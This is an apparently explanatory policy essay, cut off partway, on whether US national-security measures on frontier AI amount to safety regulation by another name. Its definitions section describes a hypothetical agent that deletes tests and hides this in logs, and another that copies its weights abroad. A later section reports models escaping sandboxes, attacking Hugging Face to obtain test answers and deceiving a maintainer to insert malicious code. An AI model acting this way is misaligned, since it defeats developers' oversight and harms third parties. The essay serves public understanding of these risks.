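# Whether national-security AI measures amount to safety regulation under another name

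## What is being compared

Since 2025 the United States government has dealt with the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems mainly through national-security measures, which it justifies by citing threats from foreign states, criminals and other hostile actors. Federal staff test new models for skills useful in hacking and weapons-making. Agencies work with AI companies to keep spies and thieves out of their laboratories. Export controls, which require a government licence to send certain goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons, restrict the sale of advanced chips abroad. Meanwhile, the country's leaders have rejected "AI safety" regulation, meaning binding duties on AI developers meant to prevent serious harm from their systems, whoever or whatever causes it. Commentators disagree over whether the security measures have brought such regulation back under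 another name.

The renaming of the AI Safety Institute shows why the question arises. The Biden administration set up the institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's Commerce Secretary, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Vice President Vance had told a summit in Paris four months earlier that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and the law firm Steptoe (2025) mentioned that remark alongside the renaming.

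Eleven months later, on 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. In June Trump signed an executive order on voluntary pre-release review. Ten days later the government directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. As a result, Anthropic withdrew both models from every customer, as it explains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

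Names are a poor guide to what these measures do. In September 2026 another order directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) advised companies that the order changed no statute and imposed no obligations on them. The 2025 renaming, by contrast, came with new instructions, which readers interpreted differently. Carvao (2025), writing the day after, saw the emphasis shift from safety to "secure innovation". A year later, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* found that the office's core work, checking models for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks, was largely unchanged.

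### Models, weights and tests

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so older models leave the category as better ones appear. Developers make such a model by running huge quantities of text and other data through a program that adjusts billions of numbers until the output is good. The final numbers are the model's weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's permission and train away its safeguards. Some developers choose to publish their weights. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), praises these open-weight models and lets developers decide whether to release them.

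Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Policymakers like it because a company can estimate it before the model exists, whereas the model's abilities become known only afterwards. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations. Compute is only a rough proxy for danger, because better methods produce more capable models with the same number of operations.

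The direct approach is a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. An evaluator might give the model a program with a known flaw and count how often it produces a working attack. NIST says developers frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. This is useful because the results are then closer to what someone could do with the model after stealing its weights or persuading it to drop its refusals. A high score doesn't show whether the model would ever attack anything without being asked.

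### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Misuse is harm done by a person who uses an AI system for a hostile purpose. For example, an extortion gang asks a model for a way into a hospital's records, and the model works as the gang intends and finds one.

Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues aims or takes actions that its developer and users did not intend. Suppose a company tells a coding agent (a model that carries out multi-step work on a computer) to make a faulty program pass its tests. The agent deletes the tests and edits the log to hide the deletion. No enemy is involved, and the damage may be slight, because an engineer who notices can restore the tests and retrain the model.

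Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably correct or stop an AI system. If the same agent copied its weights to rented servers abroad, and staff shut down the original but could not find or switch off the copies, the company would have lost control of it. Misalignment is one possible cause of loss of control, but most misaligned behaviour is far less serious.

Some cases are hard to place in these categories. The U.S. Department of Commerce told CAISI to look for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a foreign developer might build into a model. The American using such a model doesn't intend the harm, but a hostile developer does, so the case belongs with misuse. The common terms "safety" and "security" are less useful than these categories for classifying cases. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of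 Congress, describes an apparent shift from AI safety, for example "encoding alignment with human values", to AI security, for example protecting AI from cyberattacks. The gang in the hospital's records fits neither example, because nobody is attacking the model, whether or not it has safeguards.

Much of the quarrel is about timing, so the term "precautionary" also needs defining. A precautionary rule restricts an activity until it is shown to be acceptably safe, before any harm has been proved. Drug approval works this way. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, made this comparison in May 2026, when he spoke of releasing future models "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug" (Goldman, 2026, *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). The order that Trump signed four weeks later disclaimed any mandatory licence.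 CAISI's instructions are to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". That phrase leaves some room for precaution, since a tester can demonstrate a danger before anyone has suffered from it, but it is hard to apply to dangers that nobody yet knows how to demonstrate.

### What the two camps have wanted

Safety advocates wanted companies to notify the government before very large training runs, outsiders to test models before release, and laboratories to meet security standards that would prevent theft of the weights. The most demanding version of their proposals also required developers to obtain a licence, which a regulator could refuse. Biden's order adopted part of this list. It used the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence, to make companies training the largest models share certain safety test results. Trump rescinded the order on 20 January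 2025. Licensing never became federal law. Some of the support for stronger powers comes from inside the industry. Anthropic, while protesting against the withdrawal of its models, repeated that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process.

Security officials have adopted tests, laboratory security and export controls. CAISI runs the tests with other agencies, partly in classified settings. On laboratory security, the Action Plan called for government and companies to guard AI systems against "malicious cyber actors, insider threats, and others", and a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 told defence and intelligence agencies to help industry secure its data centres. The export controls cover advanced chips and the machines that make them. Steptoe expected new export rules to carry civil and criminal penalties, unlike the voluntary guidance elsewhere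 in the plan. Later measures would be familiar to safety advocates. In September 2026 the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported that under the accord they are to have internal monitoring teams and outside auditors by the end of the year, and an independent oversight committee meeting by 31 January 2027. A new federal task force has also told laboratories to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), which refers to "rogue behaviour".

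### Seven questions

Two measures can look alike from a distance and come apart on inspection. Seven questions bring out where.

1. Which tool is it? A duty to report, a test, a security standard, a licence and a ban on sale are different instruments, and a shared word such as "oversight" hides the difference.

2. What triggers it? Biden's reporting duty began with the size of a training run. Other measures begin with a test score, the destination of a shipment, or an incident. A trigger that depends on hacking ability will miss a model that is dangerous in some other way.

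3. Which threat does it address? The candidates are misuse, theft of the weights by a foreign state, misalignment and loss of control. One measure may help with several of them without anybody having planned it.

4. Whom does it bind? An agreement binds the companies that sign it. Tom's Hardware counted all five major American frontier laboratories among CAISI's partners in May 2026, which is wide coverage, but it lasts only as long as each of them wishes, and a newcomer could stay out.

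5. Under what legal authority? CAISI has no permanent standing in statute and cannot issue regulations. The Biden duty had a statute behind it, and the statute was a defence law, so a rule that its opponents attacked as safety regulation already had a national-security footing. A lack of formal compulsion can also mislead. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the June order "voluntary in form" and went on to describe the substantial institutions that it creates.

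6. How public is it? CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the government had finalised its voluntary testing framework in August and had not published it. Secrecy does not neatly divide the two camps, however. The institute's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, as the Congressional Research Service points out, made no provision for public transparency about the tests either.

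7. What follows a failure? If a drug fails its trials, the maker cannot sell it. If a model does badly in a CAISI evaluation, the agreements provide for shared information and "voluntary product improvements". An exporter who ignores a licence requirement may face prosecution.

Biden's reporting duty and CAISI's agreements can serve as a quick test of the list. Both put test results for powerful models in front of federal officials. They differ in what triggers them, whom they bind, their legal authority and who does the testing. Under the reporting duty, a company passed on its own findings, while under the agreements government staff can examine the model themselves. Which of these differences matters depends on the concern behind the question. Someone who fears an overbearing state will look first at legal authority and at what happens after a failure. For someone who fears misaligned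 AI, the third question on the list matters more than the rest.

### Tools, effects and motives

A measure designed for security can also serve safety, but it may not stop something dangerous from getting out. A locked door in a biology laboratory keeps thieves away from the virus samples, and it keeps untrained visitors from wandering in and carrying an infection home. But a door built to resist a burglar with a drill may still open at a push from inside. Limits on who can copy a model's weights are similar. They hinder foreign agents, and they may hinder a model that tries to copy itself, provided they also apply to the model's own access to the company's machines.

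"The same" can mean at least three things here, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. The claim that the tools are the same is the easiest to check, by comparing the texts that are public. Checking whether the effects are the same requires looking at what companies do differently as a result and which harms become less likely. The effects can be similar even when the tools differ. For example, the directive of June 2026 was an export control aimed at foreigners, but American customers also lost the product, as they would have if a safety regulator had recalled it.

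Motives are the hardest to establish. Hassett gave two together, that American AI should lead and that it should be safe. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Goldman she was concerned that evaluations would be "another political tool" for the administration. People in the same government want different things, and a test run for a bad reason may still find a real flaw. But motives have some effect on how long a measure will last. Officials who test models because of rivalry with China have less reason to continue once a test threatens the country's lead.

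There are three positions in the debate. The first is that the machinery of safety regulation has survived under a new label. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation takes a similar view. Its notice on the renaming, MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The second position is that guarding against adversaries is a different task, with a narrower purpose and a better claim to legitimacy. The policy section of the June order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), fits this position well. It refers to "external threats" and theft by adversaries, and it rejects stifling innovation through "overly burdensome regulation". The third position accepts that the tasks differ but sees this as the problem,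 because measures designed around spies, thieves and hackers leave out AI systems that do harm with no enemy behind them.

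## The case that the machinery is the same

The argument starts from a security aim, keeping the most capable American models out of China's hands. A government serious about this aim has to test models to learn which are dangerous, or it will waste effort guarding harmless ones. It has to know who holds the weights and keep thieves from copying them, which requires security standards inside private laboratories and someone to check that they are met. It also has to track computing power by knowing where the advanced chips are, since a rival that can't steal a model can train one on smuggled hardware. Safety advocates had already asked for testing, security standards and tracking of computing power. Their reasons included accidents and systems that escape human control, but much of the work would be the same.

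The step about weights is the weakest as a description of American policy. A government determined to keep weights from China would presumably stop American companies from publishing them, and Steptoe noted that many people in national security did worry about open-weight models, but the Action Plan praised them. Security reasoning makes the three tools attractive but doesn't require a government to adopt them all, so the case that the machinery is the same has to rest on what officials have built.

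### Biden's order and its counterparts

The obvious comparison is with *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It covered civil rights, jobs and consumer protection, but most of its demands on the developers of frontier models are in one section. In that section, Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The definition covered large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples: helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". A model with such abilities met the definition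 even if it had safeguards.

Until Commerce settled the technical details, the order used compute as a proxy for danger. It set a general reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, and one a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters also had to report them if the machines could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would finish a 10^26 training run in a million seconds, or just under twelve days.

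The table lists these duties beside later measures. Most of those come from the Action Plan of July 2025, as Steptoe summarises it, and from Trump's order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026). "Red-team" results are what testers find when they attack a model to expose its flaws.

| Subject | Order 14110 (2023) | Later counterpart | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
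| Large training runs | Compulsory reports above 10^26 operations | Under Order 14409, developers can ask whether a model in development is a covered frontier model | Voluntary; hacking ability replaces compute as the trigger |
| Safety-test results | Companies must send in their red-team results | CAISI's agreements; up to 30 days of government access under Order 14409 | Voluntary, but officials can test the model themselves |
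| Weight security | Companies must report who holds the weights and how they protect them | The Action Plan calls for joint work against hackers and insider threats | Help from government in place of a reporting duty |
| Location of compute | Companies must report where large clusters are and how powerful they are | The Action Plan recommends location checks on advanced chips | The search is for chips in "countries of concern" |
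| Orders for synthetic DNA | Federally funded researchers must buy from suppliers that follow a screening framework | The Action Plan sets a similar condition | Enforcement replaces reliance on voluntary attestation |
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act | Mostly agreements; export-control law for the directive of June 2026 | No general reporting duty |

Every row has a counterpart, so the two administrations' measures overlap more than their rhetoric suggests. Most of the later measures are looser, though the DNA rule is stricter on paper. The case for sameness is stronger because Biden's supposed safety regime was already in good part a security regime. The Defense Production Act, in the bottom row, is a defence law, and a neighbouring part of Biden's order rested on a declared national emergency over foreign hackers. That part directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud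 companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks.

The two orders are less alike in the dangers they address than in the tools they use. Until official testing guidance existed, the reports required by Biden's order had to cover any red-team work on a model's capacity for "self-replication or propagation", which is a loss-of-control concern. The threshold in Trump's order depends on "advanced cyber capabilities" alone. The reporting section of Biden's order required companies to disclose information to the government but not to get a license, so a company could report alarming results and still release the model.

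### From repeal to the FDA comparison

Trump campaigned on repealing what he called a "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation", according to the Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). He repealed it on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

The mood changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) described a "remarkable shift" among officials who had spent months dismissing national-security concerns about AI. In a Fox Business interview on 6 May, Kevin Hassett made his comparison with drug approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), adding in the fuller version quoted by Goldman that "Mythos is the first." His comparison implied much stricter control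 than Biden's order, because a company may not sell a drug until the FDA approves it.

The White House backed away almost immediately. The next day Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, reassured the technology industry in a post that the administration's strategy "empowers America's great innovators", according to Raw Story's *Top White House official forced to clean up mess* (2026), which drew on Politico's reporting. A draft order circulating that month gave the government up to 90 days with a new model, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The president called off the signing on 21 May, Fortune reported in *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026). The version he signed twelve days later set the period at 30 days before the developer releases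 the model to other "trusted partners", and it disclaimed any mandatory licence. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) interpreted this to mean that the administration wanted insight into advanced systems without a formal approval process.

Hassett's remark is therefore weak evidence of a settled plan. It is better evidence for another point the argument needs, which is that within weeks of a security scare, a senior official in an administration hostile to safety regulation turned to the strongest measure on safety advocates' list.

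### Security as the argument that wins

Some people welcome the resemblance because they think security can win support that safety never did. They found encouragement in the months after Mythos. An industry source said that talk of vetting had made Democrats more willing to negotiate over a federal AI framework, according to The Daily Signal's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026). Janet Vestal Kelly of the conservative group Alliance for a Better Future called vetting "welcome news" and argued that it could protect children and jobs, as Carvao (2026) reported in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*. A House bill of July 2026 explicitly addresses catastrophic risk, but it would put an "Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security" in charge of its rules, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section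 by Section* (2026).

Funding has lagged. Goldman reported that in January 2026, before Mythos, Congress provided up to $10 million to expand CAISI. A 2024 appropriations bill had offered up to the same amount to establish the AI Safety Institute.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the fullest statement of the welcoming view, predates all of these events. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then headed the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that governments should view AI through a national-security lens and names three threats: rival states, terrorists and other rogue actors, and AI systems that slip out of human control. It proposes combining deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness in response.

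The deterrence argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If one state races to build it alone and succeeds, its rivals face either an opponent they cannot resist or, if that state loses control, a runaway system. They therefore have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, by bribing an insider, hacking the cooling system or, at the extreme, firing missiles at the data centre. Large data centres are hard to protect, so each state can expect sabotage and has reason to hold back from racing. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

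*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the serious objection that if the leading projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and with it a risk of nuclear escalation. This objection weakens the deterrence part of the strategy much more than the nonproliferation part, which is the part that resembles safety regulation.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a nonproliferation policy to deny dangerous AI to terrorists, much as states deny them uranium. Sellers of advanced chips would apply for a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer, and inspectors would visit to check that the chips were still in place. Chips could use signal delays to determine their location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and switch themselves off in the wrong country. Laboratories would give access to model weights only to staff who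 need it. Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests and check the identity of customers who want to use sensitive abilities. Government testing of these safeguards would be mandatory, partly because much knowledge about weapons of mass destruction is classified.

They stop short of licensing models because good practice changes every year and, in their view, most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They suggest liability as a possible alternative, with developers presumed partly responsible when someone maliciously uses their systems to cause significant harm. The remaining part, competitiveness, covers domestic chip factories and drones, which security officials want anyway. It also includes legal constraints on AI agents, which others would call part of safety law.

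The choice of adversary complicates the use of this strategy as proof that security delivers safety. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to keep weights from terrorists, but they do not try to keep them from China. They consider security against a superpower implausible, and they warn that removing Chinese researchers, who make up a double-digit percentage of staff at most American AI companies, would hurt the United States. So the three tools can follow from a security aim other than the one the argument began with.

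The other detail concerns misalignment. The paper says that if people started fully automated AI research at full throttle, losing control would be "highly likely and the default". Yet the compulsory tests it proposes are for misuse. For automated research, it lists containment and monitoring measures that a project "could consider implementing", and it relies on the fear of sabotage for much of the rest. The security framing therefore produced firm duties on misuse but only advice on misalignment, even from people who worry about both.

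### Licensing by another route

Other people criticize the resemblance. They think the country rejected licensing and that officials are now introducing it as national-security policy. David Sacks, Trump's AI and crypto adviser until March 2026, has made versions of this charge for months. That March he accused Anthropic of wanting "a permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models", according to MRC Free Speech America's *David Sacks Calls Out Anthropic's Regulatory Plot to Impede AI* (2026). He calls this regulatory capture, in which an established company obtains rules that its smaller rivals struggle to meet. He has also said that AI "has become the new climate change", meaning a supposed catastrophe that people cite to justify intervention on very little evidence.

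In the same remarks, reported in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, Sacks granted that Mythos was "at the level of a cyber weapon". This concession narrows his disagreement with safety advocates to how many other commercial models will be comparable to weapons, and who decides.

His reaction to the June order followed from this. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) reproduces a post in which he praised the order because it forbade a licensing regime and because officials had agreed to apply it only to a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities". He wrote that cutting the review from 90 days to 30 was a "game changer" because laboratories could comply without delaying releases. By August he was uneasy about proposals for industry-run safety standards. Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) quotes him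 warning of a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI". FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, and most brokerage firms must join it. Sacks fears that voluntary standards and pre-release tests for AI will likewise become compulsory.

He also makes an argument about competition. In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding, at roughly 40% lower cost than its American competition. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported the result alongside his complaint about controls driven by "hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture". If a Chinese company can publish a comparable model, restrictions on American laboratories may lead the United States to lose its lead without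 denying China much. But one coding contest is weak evidence of parity, and it bears more on whether the controls are wise than on whether they are licensing.

Pro-market think tanks have made the charge more forcefully. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation complained in a post quoted by Carvao that government checks on unreleased models could slow innovation to "the speed of Washington". *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (Londoño 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". Londoño argues that a voluntary test stops being voluntary when the government can punish a company that declines it, and he reads the export-control directive against Anthropic as such a punishment. He thinks the disguise makes matters worse. In his view, the FDA is slow and open to political pressure,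 but it must decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, and the companies it regulates know the procedure, whereas AI companies under the June order know neither the standard nor how to appeal. He proposes a law with parameters "that apply only to significant risks".

The Center for American Progress, on the other side of politics, reached nearly the same conclusion: "No single step creates a licensing regime, but together they amount to one." It judges Biden's obligations "small in comparison". It also believes that government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and it wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, subject to court review. Agreement between political opponents makes their description more credible. But both rely on events from the same few weeks of 2026, when Anthropic withdrew two models and OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 to only a small group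 at the government's request. Any claim about how the government would treat a company that simply declined a test is still a prediction.

The part of the charge about voters and Congress is overstated. Trump did win an election after promising to repeal Biden's order, but the order contained no licensing for voters to reject. In Congress, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds many AI bills and little movement towards enactment. One 2025 bill, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would have required developers of models above 10^26 operations to hand over code, training data and weights for evaluation on request. It has not become law, but that does not mean Congress decided against it. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the FRONTIER Act has since revived the same threshold as a trigger for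 transparency and incident reports. It would also add audits for large developers and an emergency power. The states have come closer to a refusal. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) found that the most pro-regulatory state proposals failed, while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law. The complaint is defensible if it claims only that Congress never authorised a licensing system.

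### Whether the same tools make the same regime

The comparison with China suggests that similar tools can serve different regimes. Carvao explains that since 2023 China has required providers of public-facing generative AI services that can shape opinion or mobilise people to undergo security assessments and file details of their algorithms with the state. American officials now also look at models before release, but the Chinese assessments belong to a system of information control, backed by content restrictions. If sharing a tool meant sharing a regime, Washington would have adopted Beijing's. Carvao does not claim that it has, and warns only that without limits "a safety review can drift into a licensing regime".

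The repurposing argument holds that machinery built for one purpose can be turned to another, so its original purpose matters less than officials claim. Safety advocates find this hopeful, because an office that now tests for hacking could later test for misalignment. Critics of the administration find it alarming, and the Center for American Progress imagines officials secretly demanding changes to what a model may say as a condition of its release.

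U.S. administrations have repurposed existing laws and institutions. Biden used a defence-production law to obtain reports on whether models could copy themselves. The Trump administration applied export-control law, familiar from chips and machine tools, to a model that customers already had. The AI Safety Institute became CAISI, and the parties renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the new instructions, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

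But the argument is too broad as a general principle. Almost any public body could serve another purpose, and that doesn't mean it already does. The important questions are how many further steps a change of purpose would take and who could stop it. Trained staff, secure rooms, confidentiality terms and working relationships with the laboratories would transfer easily. Ropes & Gray points to the benchmarks run by the National Security Agency and the review window before release, which a later administration would inherit unless someone dismantled them first.

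Tests built for national security would work poorly as tests for misalignment. An official would learn little about whether a model would deceive its developer from a benchmark that measures how well it breaks into computers, and would need different experiments, some of which researchers have yet to work out. But a government could turn a voluntary test into a veto without any new science, by making a threat that companies believe. On this evidence, the fear that security machinery will become licensing is better supported than the hope that it will grow into protection against misaligned AI.

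## The case that guarding against adversaries is a different task

Dean Ball shares the fear that security agencies will take control of private AI, and he wants to give the state a defined job before it takes a larger one. Ball, the main staff writer of the July 2025 Action Plan, calls himself a libertarian on most policy and a conservative by temperament. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, an essay from his newsletter Hyperdimensional that the Foundation for American Innovation posted on 5 May 2026, he opposes pauses in AI development and "literally almost all AI regulation", including new rules on algorithmic discrimination, addiction and pricing. His one exception is that the state should manage catastrophic risks, by which he means extremely damaging events that people cause by misusing or abusing an advanced AI system. He does not include the idea that an AI might itself want to kill or enslave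 humanity.

Ball holds this position even though he thinks superintelligence is likely. In a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation whose podcast often covers AI risk, he put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at "upwards of 80%, maybe 90%". The economist Samuel Hammond holds a related view. The Center for Humane Technology's *The Narrow Path* calls his approach to AI "innovation-first", but in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Ninety-five theses on AI*, which predates the 2024 election, he argued that one can doubt most AI regulation and still favour oversight of the frontier laboratories.

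Ball has changed employers since he wrote. Before entering government he held fellowships at the Mercatus Center, a university research centre, and at Fathom, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Dean Woodley Ball*. He worked for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, at the time of both the interview and the essay. Graves and Bodach announced in *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026) that he would start at OpenAI on 6 July 2026 and stay with the foundation as a non-resident fellow. He told Axios that his new team would shape the company's frontier AI policy and internal governance (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026). That work includes proposals for legislation, according to Revolving Door Project's *Dean Ball*. He made the arguments below before he joined a company that such rules would bind, but his new job is relevant to weighing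 any later ones.

An earlier interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI and Institutional Disruption*, introduced Hammond as the foundation's senior economist. By September 2026 he was its chief economist and director of AI policy, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Samuel Hammond* (2026).

### Defence as the job of a small state

Even people who want very little government usually want it to defend the country. Ball calls national defence "a key pillar of why we have a state to begin with". If someone can use an AI model to cripple hospitals, banks or power plants, stopping them is part of a job the state already has, whereas telling a company how its software should rank job applicants is not. On this view, security measures have a better claim to legitimacy than safety regulation because they do not require citizens to accept a new purpose for government.

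Ball adds an economic reason. If a criminal used an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that did $5 trillion of damage, the victims could sue for everything the company has. Ball values the company at $800 billion, so they would still bear more than four-fifths of the loss. The company can't lose more than it is worth, so it has too little reason to spend money now on preventing a disaster that large.

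His last reason is practical, and he thinks it may be the most important. Security agencies will not ignore a technology that they can use themselves and that others can use as a weapon against the United States. Ball cites the Department of War's fight with Anthropic as a sign of how aggressively they may try to control it. He most wants to avoid a state that keeps advanced AI for itself. He thinks libertarians who deny that catastrophic risks exist will delay the agencies a little and then have no say in what they do. He would rather "own the issue" and set limits early, with private institutions between the state and the laboratories. He borrows a formula from the economist Tyler Cowen, who wants governments to have "some control, and the feeling of control, but not too much control".

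The economic reason applies equally when there is no enemy. If a company's own agent did $5 trillion of damage by mistake, the company would be as bankrupt as it would be after an attack, and would have had as little reason to prevent the damage. Even a small state's courts and police restrain not only attackers but also a man who stores dynamite carelessly beside a school. Ball leaves out misaligned AI because he thinks the danger improbable, so his principles would justify action against it if new evidence persuaded him that it was likely enough.

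Taxpayers fund an army, but much of the burden of AI security falls on particular American companies. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, in May 2026 the White House cited security when it opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access to Mythos from roughly 50 companies to 120. About 70 companies stood to go without the model, and Anthropic stood to lose their business.

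Ball has a fair reply to the complaint that this punishes the innocent. In the interview, he mocked the idea that holding the terrorist liable is enough protection: "sue Al-Qaeda. OK, thank you." A company whose product makes an attacker far more dangerous has some responsibility for reducing the danger. That justifies some burden on the company, but leaves open how large it should be and what legal process should set it. The Fable 5 directive made both questions pressing.

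### Known enemies and conjectured harms

Terrorists and extortionists have already shown that they want to do harm. The remaining uncertainty about misuse is whether a model would help them enough to matter, which evaluators can test. Anyone assessing the risk of an AI system acting against people on its own would have to establish the system's motive as well as its ability. Ball writes that catastrophic misuse is "not hypothetical", since AI systems that might enable devastating cyberattacks already exist, but he is sceptical of existential risk.

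He defended this scepticism in the interview by arguing that an AI that wanted power would do better by creating wealth than by fighting, because modern conquerors are companies and war is expensive for everyone. He said intelligent people tend to look for arrangements that benefit both sides, and he expects intelligent machines to do the same. He also doubts that an AI could take over quickly, since replacing equipment and connecting machines to the physical world takes years. He puts the odds of a model going rogue and becoming an enemy of humanity at "quite low", though above zero.

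The comparison with companies is weaker than it looks. Companies trade peacefully partly because courts punish robbery and partly because they need workers and customers. A system that people could not stop, and that could do their work itself, would have neither reason. Ball also concedes that it would be very hard to tell a world of well-aligned AI from one of misaligned AI that happens to create wealth. If so, years of good results would be poor evidence that the alignment problem had gone away.

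Events since May have made part of his distinction harder to maintain. Hammond listed several in Foundation for American Innovation's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (2026), published on 12 August. An internal OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment where the company was testing it, and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to its test. The agents were on the open internet for six days before anyone detected them. Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot also reported escapes. The UK's AI Security Institute documented ten cases of models taking unsanctioned actions online during its own tests. In one, Mythos tried to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer.

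The incidents show that an AI system can do what would be a crime if a person did it, without a foreign state, a criminal gang or anyone else hostile behind it. They fall far short of an attempt to rule humanity, and a model that cheats on a test doesn't refute Ball's argument about incentives. Ball published his essay before OpenAI disclosed the attack. Anyone who still wants to limit the state to addressing known threats now has to decide whether a documented malfunction counts as one.

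Uncertainty about a harm is also a poor reason to ignore it if the harm would be large enough. A one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $500 trillion carries the same expected loss as a certain loss of $5 trillion. Ball replies that he distrusts his own forecasts. He says he would invest his savings based on a picture of the future he was 60 or 70% confident in, but would not recommend policies that affect many people on that basis. This is a strong objection to a ban on AI research, which would do great damage if the forecast were wrong, but a much weaker objection to a duty to report test results, which would be a small burden either way. Ball also relies on forecasts about misuse, writing that biological weapons will probably become a live problem soon.

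Ball allows an exception that suggests a better version of his argument. He thinks government was right to prepare early for quantum computers, because mathematicians know with near certainty that a large one would break today's encryption, and engineers know what to replace it with. Acting early is justified here, whether or not an enemy has such a computer yet, because experts can describe both the threat and the remedy precisely. Biosecurity and cybersecurity come fairly close to that standard, as he says, but misalignment does not, though it came closer in the summer of 2026, when laboratories had actual escapes to study.

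Ball's definition of catastrophic risk includes human misuse without specifying nationality, so an adversary could be a lone American as well as a foreign spy. If any customer might be an adversary, officials can't rely on guarding the border and need measures inside the product, such as the refusals and identity checks that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. Millions of ordinary users would find these measures hard to distinguish from product regulation. The idea of an adversary can even extend to AI itself. Smith (2026) reported in *AI loses a Dallas debate* that Joe Allen, a former editor on Steve Bannon's podcast, described AI agents at a Dallas event in September 2026 as "algorithmic immigrants" who had "invaded other companies". Ball can answer that the size of the harm keeps his exception narrow, no matter who causes the harm. That answer is sound, but it gives up the claim that the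 enemy's identity makes the task different.

### A few firms and a few abilities

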